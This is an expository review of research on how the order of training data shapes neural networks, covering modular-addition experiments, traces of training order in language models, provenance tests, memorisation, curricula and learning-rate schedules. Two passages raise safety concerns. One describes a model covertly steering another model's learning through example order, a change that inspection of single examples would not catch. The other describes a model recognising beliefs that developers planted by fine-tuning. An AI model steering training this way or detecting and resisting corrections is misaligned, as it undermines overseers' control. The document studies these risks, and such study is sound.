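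The best evidence that the model learned something from the order of the data is the solution it found. Networks can solve modular addition by placing each number on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. The circle's frequency is the number of times you go around it when counting from 0 to 9,972. In the run sorted with the number 99, the strongest frequency by epoch 3 was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. The same frequency was strongest in all six seeds. When LeDoux sorted with 50 or 150 instead, the strongest frequency changed to 199 or 66 respectively, which the same calculation gives.

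### Order or batch membership?

Repeating the order of examples also fixes which examples share a batch. In the two successful runs, each batch contained the same 256 pairs in every epoch, whereas reshuffling formed new batches each time. The success could have come from the order of the batches or from which pairs were grouped together. LeDoux notes this, but treats the two as a single factor and leaves separating them to later work.

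The result about frequencies does not prove that the model used the relationships between successive examples, although LeDoux presents it as proof. There are about 30 training pairs for each possible first number, so a batch of 256 contains only eight or nine different first numbers. In the sorted order, nearly all of these are spaced 99 apart (5, 104, 203 and so on). On a circle with frequency 101, one full turn takes about 98.7 numbers, so all the first numbers in such a batch land at almost the same place. Each batch therefore contains the pattern that predicts the frequency, and the model could have learned it even if the batches had come in a different order every time.

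A direct test would be to keep the same examples in each batch and reshuffle only the order of the batches in each epoch. If the model still generalised, the cause would more likely be which examples share a batch than the order of the batches. The test should be easy to run, since LeDoux has published the code and says the main results take less than 36 hours on a single graphics processor.

The comparison has other weaknesses. LeDoux ran the reshuffled baseline with only one seed, though a bad seed is unlikely to explain a gap between 0.30% and 99.5%. All four orders also used the same learning-rate schedule and the same strength of weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. Reshuffled data might do better with settings chosen for it.

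The effect was also much smaller when the model had a larger share of the possible pairs. For addition modulo 97, with about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, the model generalised with every order except the one sorted by answer. On average over five seeds, the repeated random order took 230 epochs and reshuffling took 253. With weaker weight decay, the numbers were 1,206 and 1,776. LeDoux concludes that order matters most when the examples alone give too little to learn from. LeDoux also argues that the changing order causes much of the delay between memorising the training pairs and generalising, but *Emergence in Non-Neural Models* found the same kind of delay in a method that uses neither neural networks nor gradient descent.

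LeDoux takes these results as a safety warning. A model that prepares training data for another could influence what the second model learns through the order of the examples, and an inspector who read the examples one by one would find nothing wrong. An inspector who looked at whole batches would notice the regular spacing of the numbers in the sorted order. The repeated random order would pass both inspections, but nobody had chosen it to steer the model towards a particular solution. An independent shuffle before training, with new batches in every epoch, would remove both the repeated sequence and the repeated groups, so it should help whichever of them caused the effect.

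## Traces of training order in the finished model

A finished model retains information about the order in which it trained on its data, even though few training runs repeat one fixed order. Fine-tuning usually goes through its stages once, and pretraining goes through shuffled text once or twice. Researchers have recovered this information for whole data sets that came one after another. They have also recovered it for single documents in a shuffled stream, by pooling large numbers of examples. How often these traces change a model's answers is less clear.

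### Six data sets in a row

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned the small language model Llama-3.2-1B on six data sets, one after another, for five epochs each. The sets contained short questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when someone was born or what they did. Each person appeared in only one set, and the sets were otherwise alike. To keep the model from using facts from pretraining, the team replaced each name with an alias, a random string of letters used in every question about that person.

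The team then asked the finished model what each alias meant, a question that had not appeared in training. They recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a text, and averaged them over all the aliases in each data set to get one point per set. When the team projected the six points onto an axis running from the last set's point to the first's, the points fell in the exact order of training.

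The choice of axis guarantees only that the first and last sets are far apart, so the four sets between them could have landed in any order. An axis drawn from sets 5 and 6 alone also put all six in the right order, although axes drawn from two neighbouring early sets misplaced a few points. The team repeated the procedure in four runs with different aliases, and two of the runs used phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" instead of random letters. The lines from all four runs were roughly parallel. Since each run had its own aliases, Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model.

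The averages lined up neatly even though the individual cases overlapped a great deal. To find out whether they could date a single alias, the team trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input. Each probe learned to distinguish two data sets using 80% of their aliases, and the team tested it on the other 20%. The language model had trained on all of these aliases, including those held out from the probe.

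| What the probe had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First and last set, random-letter aliases | over 90% |
| The same, after 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed | about 63% |
| First and last set, phrase aliases | about 80% |
| The same, after 30 more mixed epochs | about 60% |
| First and last set, in a model with 8 billion weights | about 85% |
| First and last set, when training mixed all six from the start | 50% |

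The probe's accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when it used activations from the model before fine-tuning or was given shuffled labels. Neighbouring sets were harder to tell apart than distant ones, especially early in the sequence. Repeating examples wasn't necessary, since a single epoch on five times as many different examples worked equally well.

### Recency, familiarity or something else

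The trace of training order could reflect when the model was first trained on an alias or when it was last trained on it. To separate the two, Krasheninnikov and colleagues added a seventh stage that repeated one of the earlier sets. The average for that set moved to the "most recent" end of the axis, which rules out first exposure. Sometimes the sets that had originally followed it moved with it and ended up in reverse order. Sets that the model had not yet trained on lay at the opposite end. Training on a set for 15 epochs instead of five also pushed its average further towards the recent end.

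Recency alone does not easily explain the results of the mixed training. After 30 mixed epochs, the model had seen all six sets equally recently, yet their averages were still in the original order. The trace could instead reflect an average over all the times the model saw each set, which would fit better, but then the differences should have kept shrinking with more mixed epochs. Probe accuracy mostly levelled off after the first few. The team leaves the exact interpretation open. The trace may survive because it doesn't increase the loss, so no gradient removes it.

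Differences in confidence or activation size, the simplest explanation, seem to account for little of the probes' accuracy. A model that has just trained on the sixth set may be more confident in its answers about those aliases, or its activations may be larger. To test this, the team took a model fine-tuned in two stages and measured 13 statistics for each alias, six describing the activations and seven describing the model's output, such as how evenly it spread its probability over possible next tokens. For each group of statistics, they divided the aliases into bins by their combined values, kept equal numbers of early and late aliases in each bin, and trained new probes on the remaining aliases. A probe that relied on these statistics should then do little better than guessing. Compared with random samples of the same size, the matching noticeably changed accuracy at only two of the last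 ten token positions. Matching on features of text that the model generated from each position lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, far too little to explain the result.

Matching rules out only the differences the team measured, so the direction could still reflect a subtler kind of familiarity. An axis from "never seen" to "seen" also sorted the sets by training order, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that this axis and the direction might both reflect how the model encodes confidence.

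With further fine-tuning, a model can learn to report which of two training stages an alias came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases left out of that fine-tuning. The experiments don't show that models use this information without such training. The team is concerned with cases where developers change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. A model that could tell that several of its beliefs arrived together and recently might recognise them as planted.

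The evidence comes from artificial data and models with at most 8 billion weights. It also concerns blocks of data; single examples left a much weaker trace. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased even that trace. A shuffled pretraining run has no such blocks, so any trace of its order has to come from many single examples.

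### A test that uses the shuffle

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found such traces while studying how the developer of a published language model could tell whether someone else's chatbot is a modified copy of it. The developer knows the order in which the original model was trained on its examples. If models memorize later examples slightly better, a copy should assign them slightly higher likelihoods, and an unrelated model should not. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing shows through the new.

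The test uses a random sample of training examples and the position of each in the training run. It calculates the rank correlation between these positions and the likelihoods the suspect model assigns to the examples. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the suspect model has no connection with the developer's training run. Then the shuffle could have put the examples in any other order with equal probability, and the suspect model would have been the same. The p-value is therefore the share of many random reassignments of the positions that give a correlation at least as high as the real one. With five examples there are 120 possible orders, so perfect agreement would happen by chance once in 120 times. For large samples, a standard formula replaces the reassignment.

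This reasoning assumes nothing about the texts except that the developer shuffled them. An unrelated model would pass as unrelated even if it had trained on all the same texts, provided it saw them in an independent order. The test also works like a randomised experiment, because chance decides each text's position. In the developer's own model, a correlation too large for chance must come from the position itself, since the shuffle doesn't systematically place easier texts later.

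Some texts are much easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce this noise by subtracting each text's log-likelihood under an unrelated reference model. They then need about a tenth as many queries to reach a similar p-value.

The test covered 41 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion weights, 29 based on Pythia and 12 on OLMo, another family with public training data. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The exceptions among the Pythia models were all of the smallest size tested. Fine-tuning had badly damaged three of these, raising their loss on pretraining text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6.

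The traces can persist through much more training. In a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the order of the first epoch was still detectable after another 544 billion tokens. The team also trained small models for up to ten epochs, reshuffling the data each time, and could detect the orders of many earlier epochs in the final weights. The test also revealed a probable mistake in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model, whose likelihoods matched the order of a different version of the data set from the one listed (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

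Order also leaves a trace in the text a model writes. One version of the test counts how often phrases from the suspect text occur in each part of the training run, but it needs at least several hundred thousand tokens of text. A more sensitive version repeats the last part of training with the data reshuffled and checks whether the suspect text is more likely under the original model than under the retrained ones. In small models, this version needed only a few hundred tokens, but it stopped working if the suspect had fine-tuned the copy on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

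### Why a count of memorised text looks flat

The correlations behind these tiny p-values are typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A different method can easily miss an effect this small, and an earlier study of the Pythia models found none.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Pythia* that training order has little effect on memorisation, so developers can't protect sensitive text by placing it at the start or end of training. They had expected models to memorise more of the text that came late in training. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then compared the number of memorised sequences in each group of 512 with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. The fit was extremely good for the model with 12 billion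 weights.

Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose the correlation between likelihood and position is 0.02. If you pick two training examples at random, the later one has the higher likelihood about 50.7% of the time. A sample of 1,000 examples would be too small to reveal this, because the standard error of the correlation is about 1/√1,000, or 0.032. With 100,000 examples the standard error is 0.0032, so the correlation is about 6 standard errors from zero. If there were no real correlation, a value that high would occur in fewer than one in a billion samples.

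The count also discards most of the information in the likelihoods, because a slightly higher likelihood changes the count only if the model was just short of reproducing the sequence exactly. Whether a sequence counts as memorised can also change when the test is repeated. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tried to reproduce sequences from a published list of what Pythia models had memorised and failed for 10 to 20% of them. They think small numerical differences between computer systems probably caused the failures.

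Comparing the counts with a Poisson distribution also ignores where in training each group came, so the good fit rules out a large effect of position but not a modest one. If a group contained five memorised sequences on average, and the rate rose steadily from 4.75 at the start of training to 5.25 at the end, the variance of the counts would be 5.02 instead of 5, a difference too small to see on a plot. But a Pythia run contains about 286,000 groups of 512 sequences, and correlating their counts with their positions would reveal the trend at more than 30 standard errors.

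For many memorised sequences, position in the training data may hardly matter. Eichin and colleagues sampled 64 memorised sequences for each Pythia model. Half were rare, with at most five copies in the training data, and half had more. When a text occurs dozens of times, the position of any one copy reveals little about when the model last saw it. By step 10,000 of 143,000, the model with 1 billion weights already predicted over 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences. Even if it got every token right in the common half, this implies more than 60% in the rare half. Yet a sequence with five copies at random places would have only about a 30% chance of having appeared by then, so the model must have predicted many of these tokens from similar text rather than from the sequence itself.

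Eichin and colleagues also examined what works against memorisation, by attributing changes in the loss on a sequence to the training data responsible. For sequences with many copies, steps on other training data tended to raise the loss, so these steps kept partly overwriting the sequences and the copies were needed to restore them. Steps on other data had almost no average effect on memorised sequences with few copies, which may explain why the model could keep them. This is relevant to why some text survives later training, but it doesn't test the effect of a sequence's position in the training order, because the team simulated a training step on each sequence at a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different moments in training), regardless of when the sequence had actually appeared.

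### Position and the learning rate

Counting exact reproductions has another weakness, which is that a model may be able to complete an easy text without ever having trained on it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, instead define memorisation as the difference that training on a text makes to its likelihood. Nobody can observe the same model with and without that training, so they estimate the difference with a method from econometrics:

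effect of training = change on the trained texts − change on held-out texts

Both changes are measured from just before the model trained on the texts to some later checkpoint. If the average log-likelihood per token rises from −3.0 to −2.6 on the trained texts and from −3.0 to −2.7 on held-out texts, the estimated effect is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The method assumes that the model would have improved equally on both groups without training on the first, which is plausible when texts are assigned to the groups at random.

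Lesci and colleagues applied this to 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, with a Pythia checkpoint every 1,000 steps during the first epoch. Training on a text had the largest immediate effect early in the run, when the learning rate was high. Much of that effect faded over about the next 25,000 steps, and then it levelled off. At the end of the epoch, the most recent batches had the strongest remaining effect. For many earlier batches, it was too small to distinguish from zero. However, with about 100 sequences for each 1,000 steps, the method couldn't have detected an effect as small as the correlations in the shuffle test. Larger models retained more, and the smallest, with 70 million weights, retained nothing measurable.

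Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning-rate schedule gives late text its advantage. At a high learning rate, each step changes the weights more, so the model learns more from that step but also loses more of what it learned earlier. What the model learns near the end of training survives because the rate is low by then, and steps at a low rate erase less, though they also teach the model less. Lesci and colleagues did not test this by varying the schedule. The schedule can't be the only cause of recency effects, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues found one in fine-tuning with a constant learning rate.

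The paper recommends placing text early if a model should learn from it but not memorise it, which contradicts the advice from Biderman and colleagues. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistical methods. The flat count is more relevant to a developer who worries about exact reproduction. Early placement slightly lowers the average likelihood of a text, but nobody has shown that it stops the model from reciting the text.

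In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) studied the question as a privacy problem. They define an example as forgotten when an attack can no longer detect, above a chosen success rate, whether the model trained on it. To get a clear signal, they added unusual examples that a model can get right only by memorising them, then continued training without them.

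In one experiment, researchers inserted such pictures into the training of an image classifier at epoch 50, repeating each ten times. The attack's precision stayed high for many epochs, taking ten epochs, or about 50,000 steps, to fall to roughly 65%. A speech-recognition model and a language model with 110 million weights also became less vulnerable over time. In the language model, this held for every number of copies tested, from 1 to 100.

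A model can forget an example in this sense even though the example still affects its weights. Jagielski and colleagues found that models trained with no randomness did not forget, and identified randomness in training as a likely cause of forgetting. Jordan's experiments suggest how this could work. Changing only the first batch still altered the finished network, but nobody could trace the change back to that batch. The shuffle test succeeds where an attack on one example fails because it combines very weak evidence from thousands of examples.

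### Does order matter mainly where data conflict?

These results suggest that order matters little when the training data is shuffled. A rank correlation of 0.02 accounts for 0.04% of the variation in the ranks, and Jordan's image networks had nearly the same accuracy on new pictures whatever order they trained in. But order can have large effects in staged training, as with catastrophic forgetting.

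The two readings could both be right if order matters mainly where the data conflict. When two examples require different answers to the same question, a model can't satisfy both, and its answer is more likely to match the more recent one. If the examples concern different things, the model can learn both in either order.

The calculation for two batches partly supports this. In the example in which batch A pulled the weight towards 1 and batch B towards −1, swapping the two always changed the result by 2η², however long the model had already trained. Now suppose that the losses are again quadratic, but one setting of the weights is best for both batches. At a distance d from that setting, the gradients are H_A d and H_B d, so the difference between the two orders is

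η²(H_B H_A − H_A H_B)d

As training brings the weights closer to the shared optimum, d shrinks and so does the effect of order.

The conflict in this calculation is between gradients, though, which can conflict even when no statements contradict each other. A classifier can fail to learn from pictures sorted by label, although the pictures are consistent with each other. No two examples contradicted each other in LeDoux's modular addition either, but a repeated order (or the fixed batches that came with it) determined whether training succeeded. Order also leaves traces when the data doesn't conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used different people in each stage, and Kuditipudi and colleagues found their correlations in ordinary shuffled text. The proposal is therefore wrong about what the weights retain, but it could still be a good guide to when order changes an answer.

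An experiment by Biderman and colleagues comes closer to a real conflict between earlier and later data. They went back to a checkpoint 7% before the end of pretraining and repeated the rest of the run with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. At every model size they tried, this reduced the model's tendency to match pronouns to occupations by stereotype. The model with 6.9 billion weights switched from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. That is a large change for the last 7% of the data, especially because the learning rate is low by then. But they did not try the same replacement at the start of training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coming last from the effect of the altered text.

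Facts that change over time look like a natural test for traces of training order. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 cases in which one person replaced another in a position, such as head of government or football coach. For each case, they compared the probabilities of the old and new names in four open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, first with a plain question about who holds the position and then with a date added. They looked for cases in which a model preferred the old name without the date but the new name with it.

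This pattern appeared in 4 to 10% of the cases in which a model gave the new name a reasonable probability when the question had a date. When a short date phrase was added before the plain question, the models gave the new name a higher probability than the old one in 61 to 81% of these conflicts. That figure is high partly because the study had selected cases in which another dated question already worked. It also measures only a choice between two names. When the models wrote freely, they often named nobody, and no method reliably produced the new name. Still, the results show that a model can contain usable information about a newer fact and favour the older one by default.

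This need not contradict the idea that the data seen last have the most influence, because the date of a text is not its position in training. After shuffling, an article from 2015 can come after one from 2023, so statements of the old and new facts are mixed and neither has the advantage of coming last. The number of statements may matter more, since the former holder of a position has often had years of coverage by the time a successor takes over. Hossain and colleagues mention this explanation but test it only indirectly, by comparing models that also differ in their training data and other respects. They neither varied nor observed the training order, and they leave the analysis of checkpoints to later work. Their results are therefore compatible with either a strong effect of order on conflicting facts or no effect.

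A proper test would train two copies of one model on the same two versions of each fact, with equal numbers of statements, and change only which version comes last. A third copy, trained on both versions shuffled together, would show which version the model tends to give when neither comes last. Training on text in date order is closer to this test than shuffled pretraining, but it also changes the order of everything else. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list contradictory statements in different training stages among their questions for future work.

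## Choosing the order on purpose: easy first, best last, oldest first

Developers sometimes choose the order of training data deliberately. They may put easy examples first so that the model can build on them, the best data last so that the model has little time to forget it, or old texts before new ones so that recent facts replace outdated ones. How well this works depends on how much an example's position in training changes its effect on the final weights, which depends largely on the learning-rate schedule.

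### Building a curriculum

A curriculum needs a score, a sorting rule and a pacing rule. The score estimates how difficult or how good each example is. For text, it can be as simple as length or a readability formula, or a measure from another model, such as a small language model's loss on the text. The sorting rule sets the order, such as easy to hard. The pacing rule sets how long training stays at each level.

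Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, tested several pacing rules. They divided their text into N groups of equal size, numbered here from 0 for the easiest to N − 1 for the hardest. With a budget of T tokens, linear pacing takes T/N tokens from each group in turn. Quadratic pacing takes more from the harder groups, so that group i supplies

T × (i + 1)² / (1² + 2² + … + N²)

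With ten groups, quadratic pacing takes 0.26% of the tokens from the easiest group and 26% from the hardest. Inverse quadratic pacing reverses these shares. Both rules change which texts the model trains on as well as their order, so if such a model beats one trained on a random sample, the cause may be the selection of texts rather than their order.

Bengio, Louradour, Collobert and Weston popularized easy-first training in *Curriculum Learning* (2009), which proposed that going from easy to hard examples could speed up training and lead to a better final model. But in *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur found little gain for image classifiers trained to convergence on clean data, although easy-first orders did help when training was short or many labels were wrong. Pretraining a language model is somewhat like those cases, because the text is noisy and the model usually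 sees it only once.

### Easy text first

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion weights on 10 billion tokens and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. When they sorted a fixed set of texts by variety of vocabulary, the model's best score was 1.8% higher than with shuffled data, and it needed 17.9% fewer steps. For most of the six difficulty measures they tried, the lead over shuffled data was clearest in the first 4 billion tokens and had nearly disappeared by the end. Sorting by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly, gave an early lead followed by a drop. The team suspects that the texts with the highest perplexity, which come last in this order, are often noise.

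The largest gains came from using a curriculum only at the beginning. A model that started with text sorted by vocabulary and then trained on 10 billion shuffled tokens scored 3.5% higher than one that trained on shuffled text throughout. After 100 billion tokens, the lead was still about 3.1 percentage points, and a model with 3 billion weights gained 2.0%. The effect lasted surprisingly long, given that Jordan's image networks ended with nearly the same accuracy regardless of the order of their training data.

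Some of the gain may be luck. The run that gained 3.5% continued from the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score, and starting from the last checkpoint reduced the gain to 2.6%. Some of the benchmarks were also too hard for models of this size. In a separate comparison of hardware, a model with 0.5 billion weights did no better than guessing on two of them, scoring 19% on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, and 49% on WinoGrande, where each has two. Still, Zhang and colleagues ran six of their curricula and the baseline three times each, and the results hardly overlapped.

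They also checked whether the order itself mattered. For three curricula in which performance peaked early, they shuffled the text used before the peak and trained a new model on it. This model did better than one trained on a random sample of all the text, but worse than the one trained on the same text in sorted order. Part of the gain therefore came from leaving out the hardest text and part from the order.

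In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights for much longer, on 300 billion tokens. They used the same text samples in four orders. One was random. The others sorted the samples by the average age at which people learn their words, by how common the words are, or by verb variation (the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs).

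The effects on grammar depended on the training order and the model's size. In the tests below, the model has to give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test and order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A type of question, random order | 42.4 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| The same, sorted by verb variation | 54.6 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
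| Superlative quantifiers, random order | 61.9 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| The same, sorted by word frequency | 35.5 | 62.6 | 43.8 | 80.5 | 89.1 |

Elgaar and Amiri selected these tests for their large differences, so the tests are not typical. In the largest model, both differences are small and have changed sign.

The curricula also made training steadier in small models. Elgaar and Amiri measured the gradient noise scale, the variance of the gradients between batches divided by the squared size of the average gradient. At 14 to 70 million weights, the noise scale tended to be higher with random order. In small models trained in random order, the loss also started to rise again late in training. By 410 million weights the orders differed little, and a comparison of two orders at 1 billion weights followed the same trend. These results give little reason to expect a benefit in models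 of the size people now use.

### Difficulty and source

In a mixed collection of text, sorting by difficulty also sorts by source. Elgaar and Amiri's experiment used data from the Pile, a collection of code, scientific papers, web pages and other material. Sorting by word frequency put much of the code from GitHub near the start, medical abstracts near the middle and general web text near the end. The Pythia models predict code easily, so this order starts with easy text even though it starts with rare words. The scoring tool gives many code tokens a frequency of zero because they aren't in its dictionary. Texts such as lists of Spanish verbs with translations are at the other end of the verb-variation ranking.

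A gain could therefore come from the gradual rise in difficulty, from seeing code before prose, or from ending on text that resembles the tests. As a control, Elgaar and Amiri trained a model with 31 million weights on the verb-variation order in reverse. This model lost the accuracy advantage of the original order, so the direction mattered, but the reversal also changed the order of the sources.

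Sorting each source separately and keeping its share of every batch constant would remove this confusion. *Puro-2B*, a 2026 report on a small language model, describes a curriculum that sorts the text within each component of the data while keeping the mixture fixed. Comparing that order with a sort across all components would show how much of the effect comes from the sources.

A curriculum may help by changing the size of the training steps rather than by putting easy examples early. *Curriculum Learning with Adam* (2023) studied curricula in which a teacher model sets how much each example counts in the loss. The improvement persisted when the researchers kept the pattern of these weights over time but no longer matched them to particular examples. The benefit came from the weights growing during training. Larger weights make larger gradients, so the curriculum can change the step size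 much as a different learning-rate schedule would. With properly tuned settings, Adam (a widely used optimizer) did as well or better without a curriculum.

### Orders for mathematics problems

In fine-tuning, the order of the data can be associated with large differences in score, but no order has consistently been best. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 20,000 mathematics problems. They sorted the problems from easy to hard and from hard to easy by each of ten measures of difficulty, including the number of reasoning steps in the solution and the model's uncertainty.

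Trained on shuffled data, Llama 3.1 8B solved 62.5% of the problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With the 20 sorted orders, its score ranged from 56.8% to 70.9%. The best order started with the problems that needed the most reasoning steps. For Gemma 3 4B, the same order raised the GSM8K score by 2.5 points but lowered the score on another benchmark, MathBench, by 5.1.

Each test used 512 problems, which gives a score near 60% a standard error of about 2.2 points. That is too small to explain the whole range for Llama, but results also vary between fine-tuning runs, and Jia and colleagues report a single score for each setting, including the shuffled baseline. On a set of word problems called ASDiv, Mistral 7B scored 68.6% after shuffled training, 74.2% with the fewest reasoning steps first and 73.2% with the most first. Of the 20 orders, 18 beat the shuffled run. If the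 direction matters, opposite orders should not bring nearly the same gain, so the shuffled run may have turned out badly by chance. Several shuffled runs per model would show whether it did.

Jia and colleagues conclude that whether to start with easy or hard examples depends on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty. Their data support the claim that no single order is best everywhere. Their more specific advice is less well supported. They say in their summary that starting with hard examples often works better on harder tasks, but in their results for problem difficulty, starting with easy examples works better on those tasks.

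### The weight of an example

A model with a single weight w shows why the learning-rate schedule matters for all these plans. Suppose that example t has the loss ½h(w − x_t)², so it pulls w towards the value x_t. The curvature h says how steeply the loss rises on either side. A step with learning rate η_t changes the weight to

(1 − η_t h)w + η_t h x_t

The step adds a share of x_t and shrinks what all the earlier examples contributed. After the last step, the share of x_t in the final weight is

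h × η_t × the product of (1 − η_s h) over all later steps s

Lesci and colleagues described this trade-off between learning from new examples and keeping what came from old ones. The table gives the shares for 100 steps with h = 1. In one column, the rate falls linearly from 0.1 to 0.001. In the other, it stays at 0.1, as in the earlier example with two losses.

| Step | Share, falling rate | Share, constant rate |
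|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.000003 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.0005 |
| 69 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| 80 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Last ten steps together | 0.054 | 0.65 |

With a constant learning rate, the last tenth of the data determines about two thirds of the result. With the falling rate, it determines only about 5%, less than the 10% it would if all the examples counted equally. A developer using the falling rate would do better to put the best tenth of the data around step 69 than at the end, because ten steps there together determine about 19% of the result.

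In return, the falling rate reduces noise. If each x_t is the true value plus independent noise, the final weight is about as noisy as an average of 70 examples, compared with 19 for the constant rate. A schedule that gives the last examples a lot of weight effectively averages over fewer examples.

The best position also depends on the curvature. With h = 10, the largest share moves to step 91. With h = 0.01, later steps erase so little that the share follows the learning rate, and the first example counts about 95 times as much as the last. A real network has both steep and shallow directions, so this calculation can't give one best position for it.

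### Best data last

Many developers of language models now divide pretraining into a long stage on general web text and a shorter one, often called mid-training, with a higher share of high-quality data. They put the better data last because the model has less time to forget it. But the learning rate is usually close to zero by then, which makes each update to the model smaller.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the conflict directly in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, either in random order or sorted from the lowest quality score to the highest. A small classifier had scored each document's quality by its similarity to sources such as popular explanations on Reddit.

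With a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a much lower validation loss than random order. Most of this advantage disappeared when the rate decayed, and it shrank further with a longer decay or a lower final rate. Sorting the text within each of three successive stages moves some good data away from the end. When the rate decayed, this did better than a full sort but worse than random order. The full sort was best with a constant rate.

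The validation loss exaggerates the benefit, though. The validation set consisted of high-quality text, the same kind that the sorted run had just trained on. With the order reversed, the validation loss rose as the training text became less similar to the validation set. The table's averages over eight benchmarks are a better test of general ability.

| Learning rate | Random order | Worst to best | Difference |
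|---|---|---|---|
| Falls along a cosine curve throughout | 49.13 | 49.73 | +0.60 |
| Constant, then falls near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |
| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 | +1.01 |

The last row uses Luo and colleagues' method of keeping the learning rate constant and averaging the weights of the last six checkpoints. Averaging cancels much of the jitter that a falling rate would remove, while the constant rate keeps each step large enough for the model to learn from the good data.

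The difference in the last row overstates the practical gain, because few developers would train on shuffled data without decay. The sorted model beat the best random-order result by only 0.39 points, which could be due to chance. The scores on ARC-Challenge, one of the eight benchmarks, are consistent with a test of 299 questions. A test that small would give each score a standard error of almost 3 points, and the average across benchmarks a standard error of at least 0.35. When only a small part of the data was high quality, the gain over random order with a decaying learning rate was larger, at 1.20 points. Lowering the rate to about a third of its peak and averaging checkpoints brought the reported gain to 1.64 points, though this compares the best of several settings with a single standard baseline.

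Luo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found little benefit from curricula because they used decaying learning rates. They include Zhang and colleagues among these studies, but Zhang and colleagues write that they kept the rate fixed. The gains Zhang and colleagues found therefore fit the explanation better than Luo and colleagues realised. However, a curriculum that beats random order at a fixed rate may not beat random order with a good decay schedule. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that, in its longer runs, lowering the rate linearly to zero did about 0.84% better than the best schedule that held the rate constant before decaying. Developers who give up decay to use a curriculum have to make up a similar loss before they see any net benefit. However, *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models pretrained without decay do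 better after fine-tuning.

*Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) interprets Luo and colleagues' finding differently. On this view, learning-rate decay averages over the order of the data, so "order matters" and "order does not matter" describe the two ends of one range of schedules. The one-weight example supports this idea, except that the average is far from even, because with the falling rate the examples at the start and end of training count for very little.

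### Finding the best place for good data

If a decaying schedule gives the last examples little weight, a developer can keep the schedule and move the good data earlier. To find out where it should go, researchers measure a finished model's loss on its own training batches, in the order it saw them. If all the batches contain similar text, a low loss on one suggests that the model still retains much of what it learned there.

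*Straight to Zero* used this test on models trained with several learning-rate schedules. When the rate fell linearly to zero, the loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the end of training, so the paper warns that the final stretch may be the wrong place for the best and most recent data. When the rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak, the models overfitted strongly to the last data. A quality curriculum works because the last examples carry heavy weight, but that weight can also make a model overfit to them.

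*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested whether the loss curve shows where to put good data. The researchers trained several models, placing the same high-quality text in a different tenth of each run. The best validation loss came from placing the text where the curve was lowest. With a learning rate that drops in steps, the lowest point can come well before the end of training.

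Measuring the curve requires a finished run, which is too late for a large model, but the researchers found that they could predict it. Their method relies on a property of AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − η_s λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, and then adds an update. The update from step t therefore enters the final weights with the factor

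η_t × the product of (1 − η_s λ) over all later steps s

This has the same form as the share in the one-weight example, with λ in place of the curvature. Different combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size produced the same curve as long as older updates faded equally fast. The researchers used the method to improve a model with 3.9 billion weights trained on 900 billion tokens.

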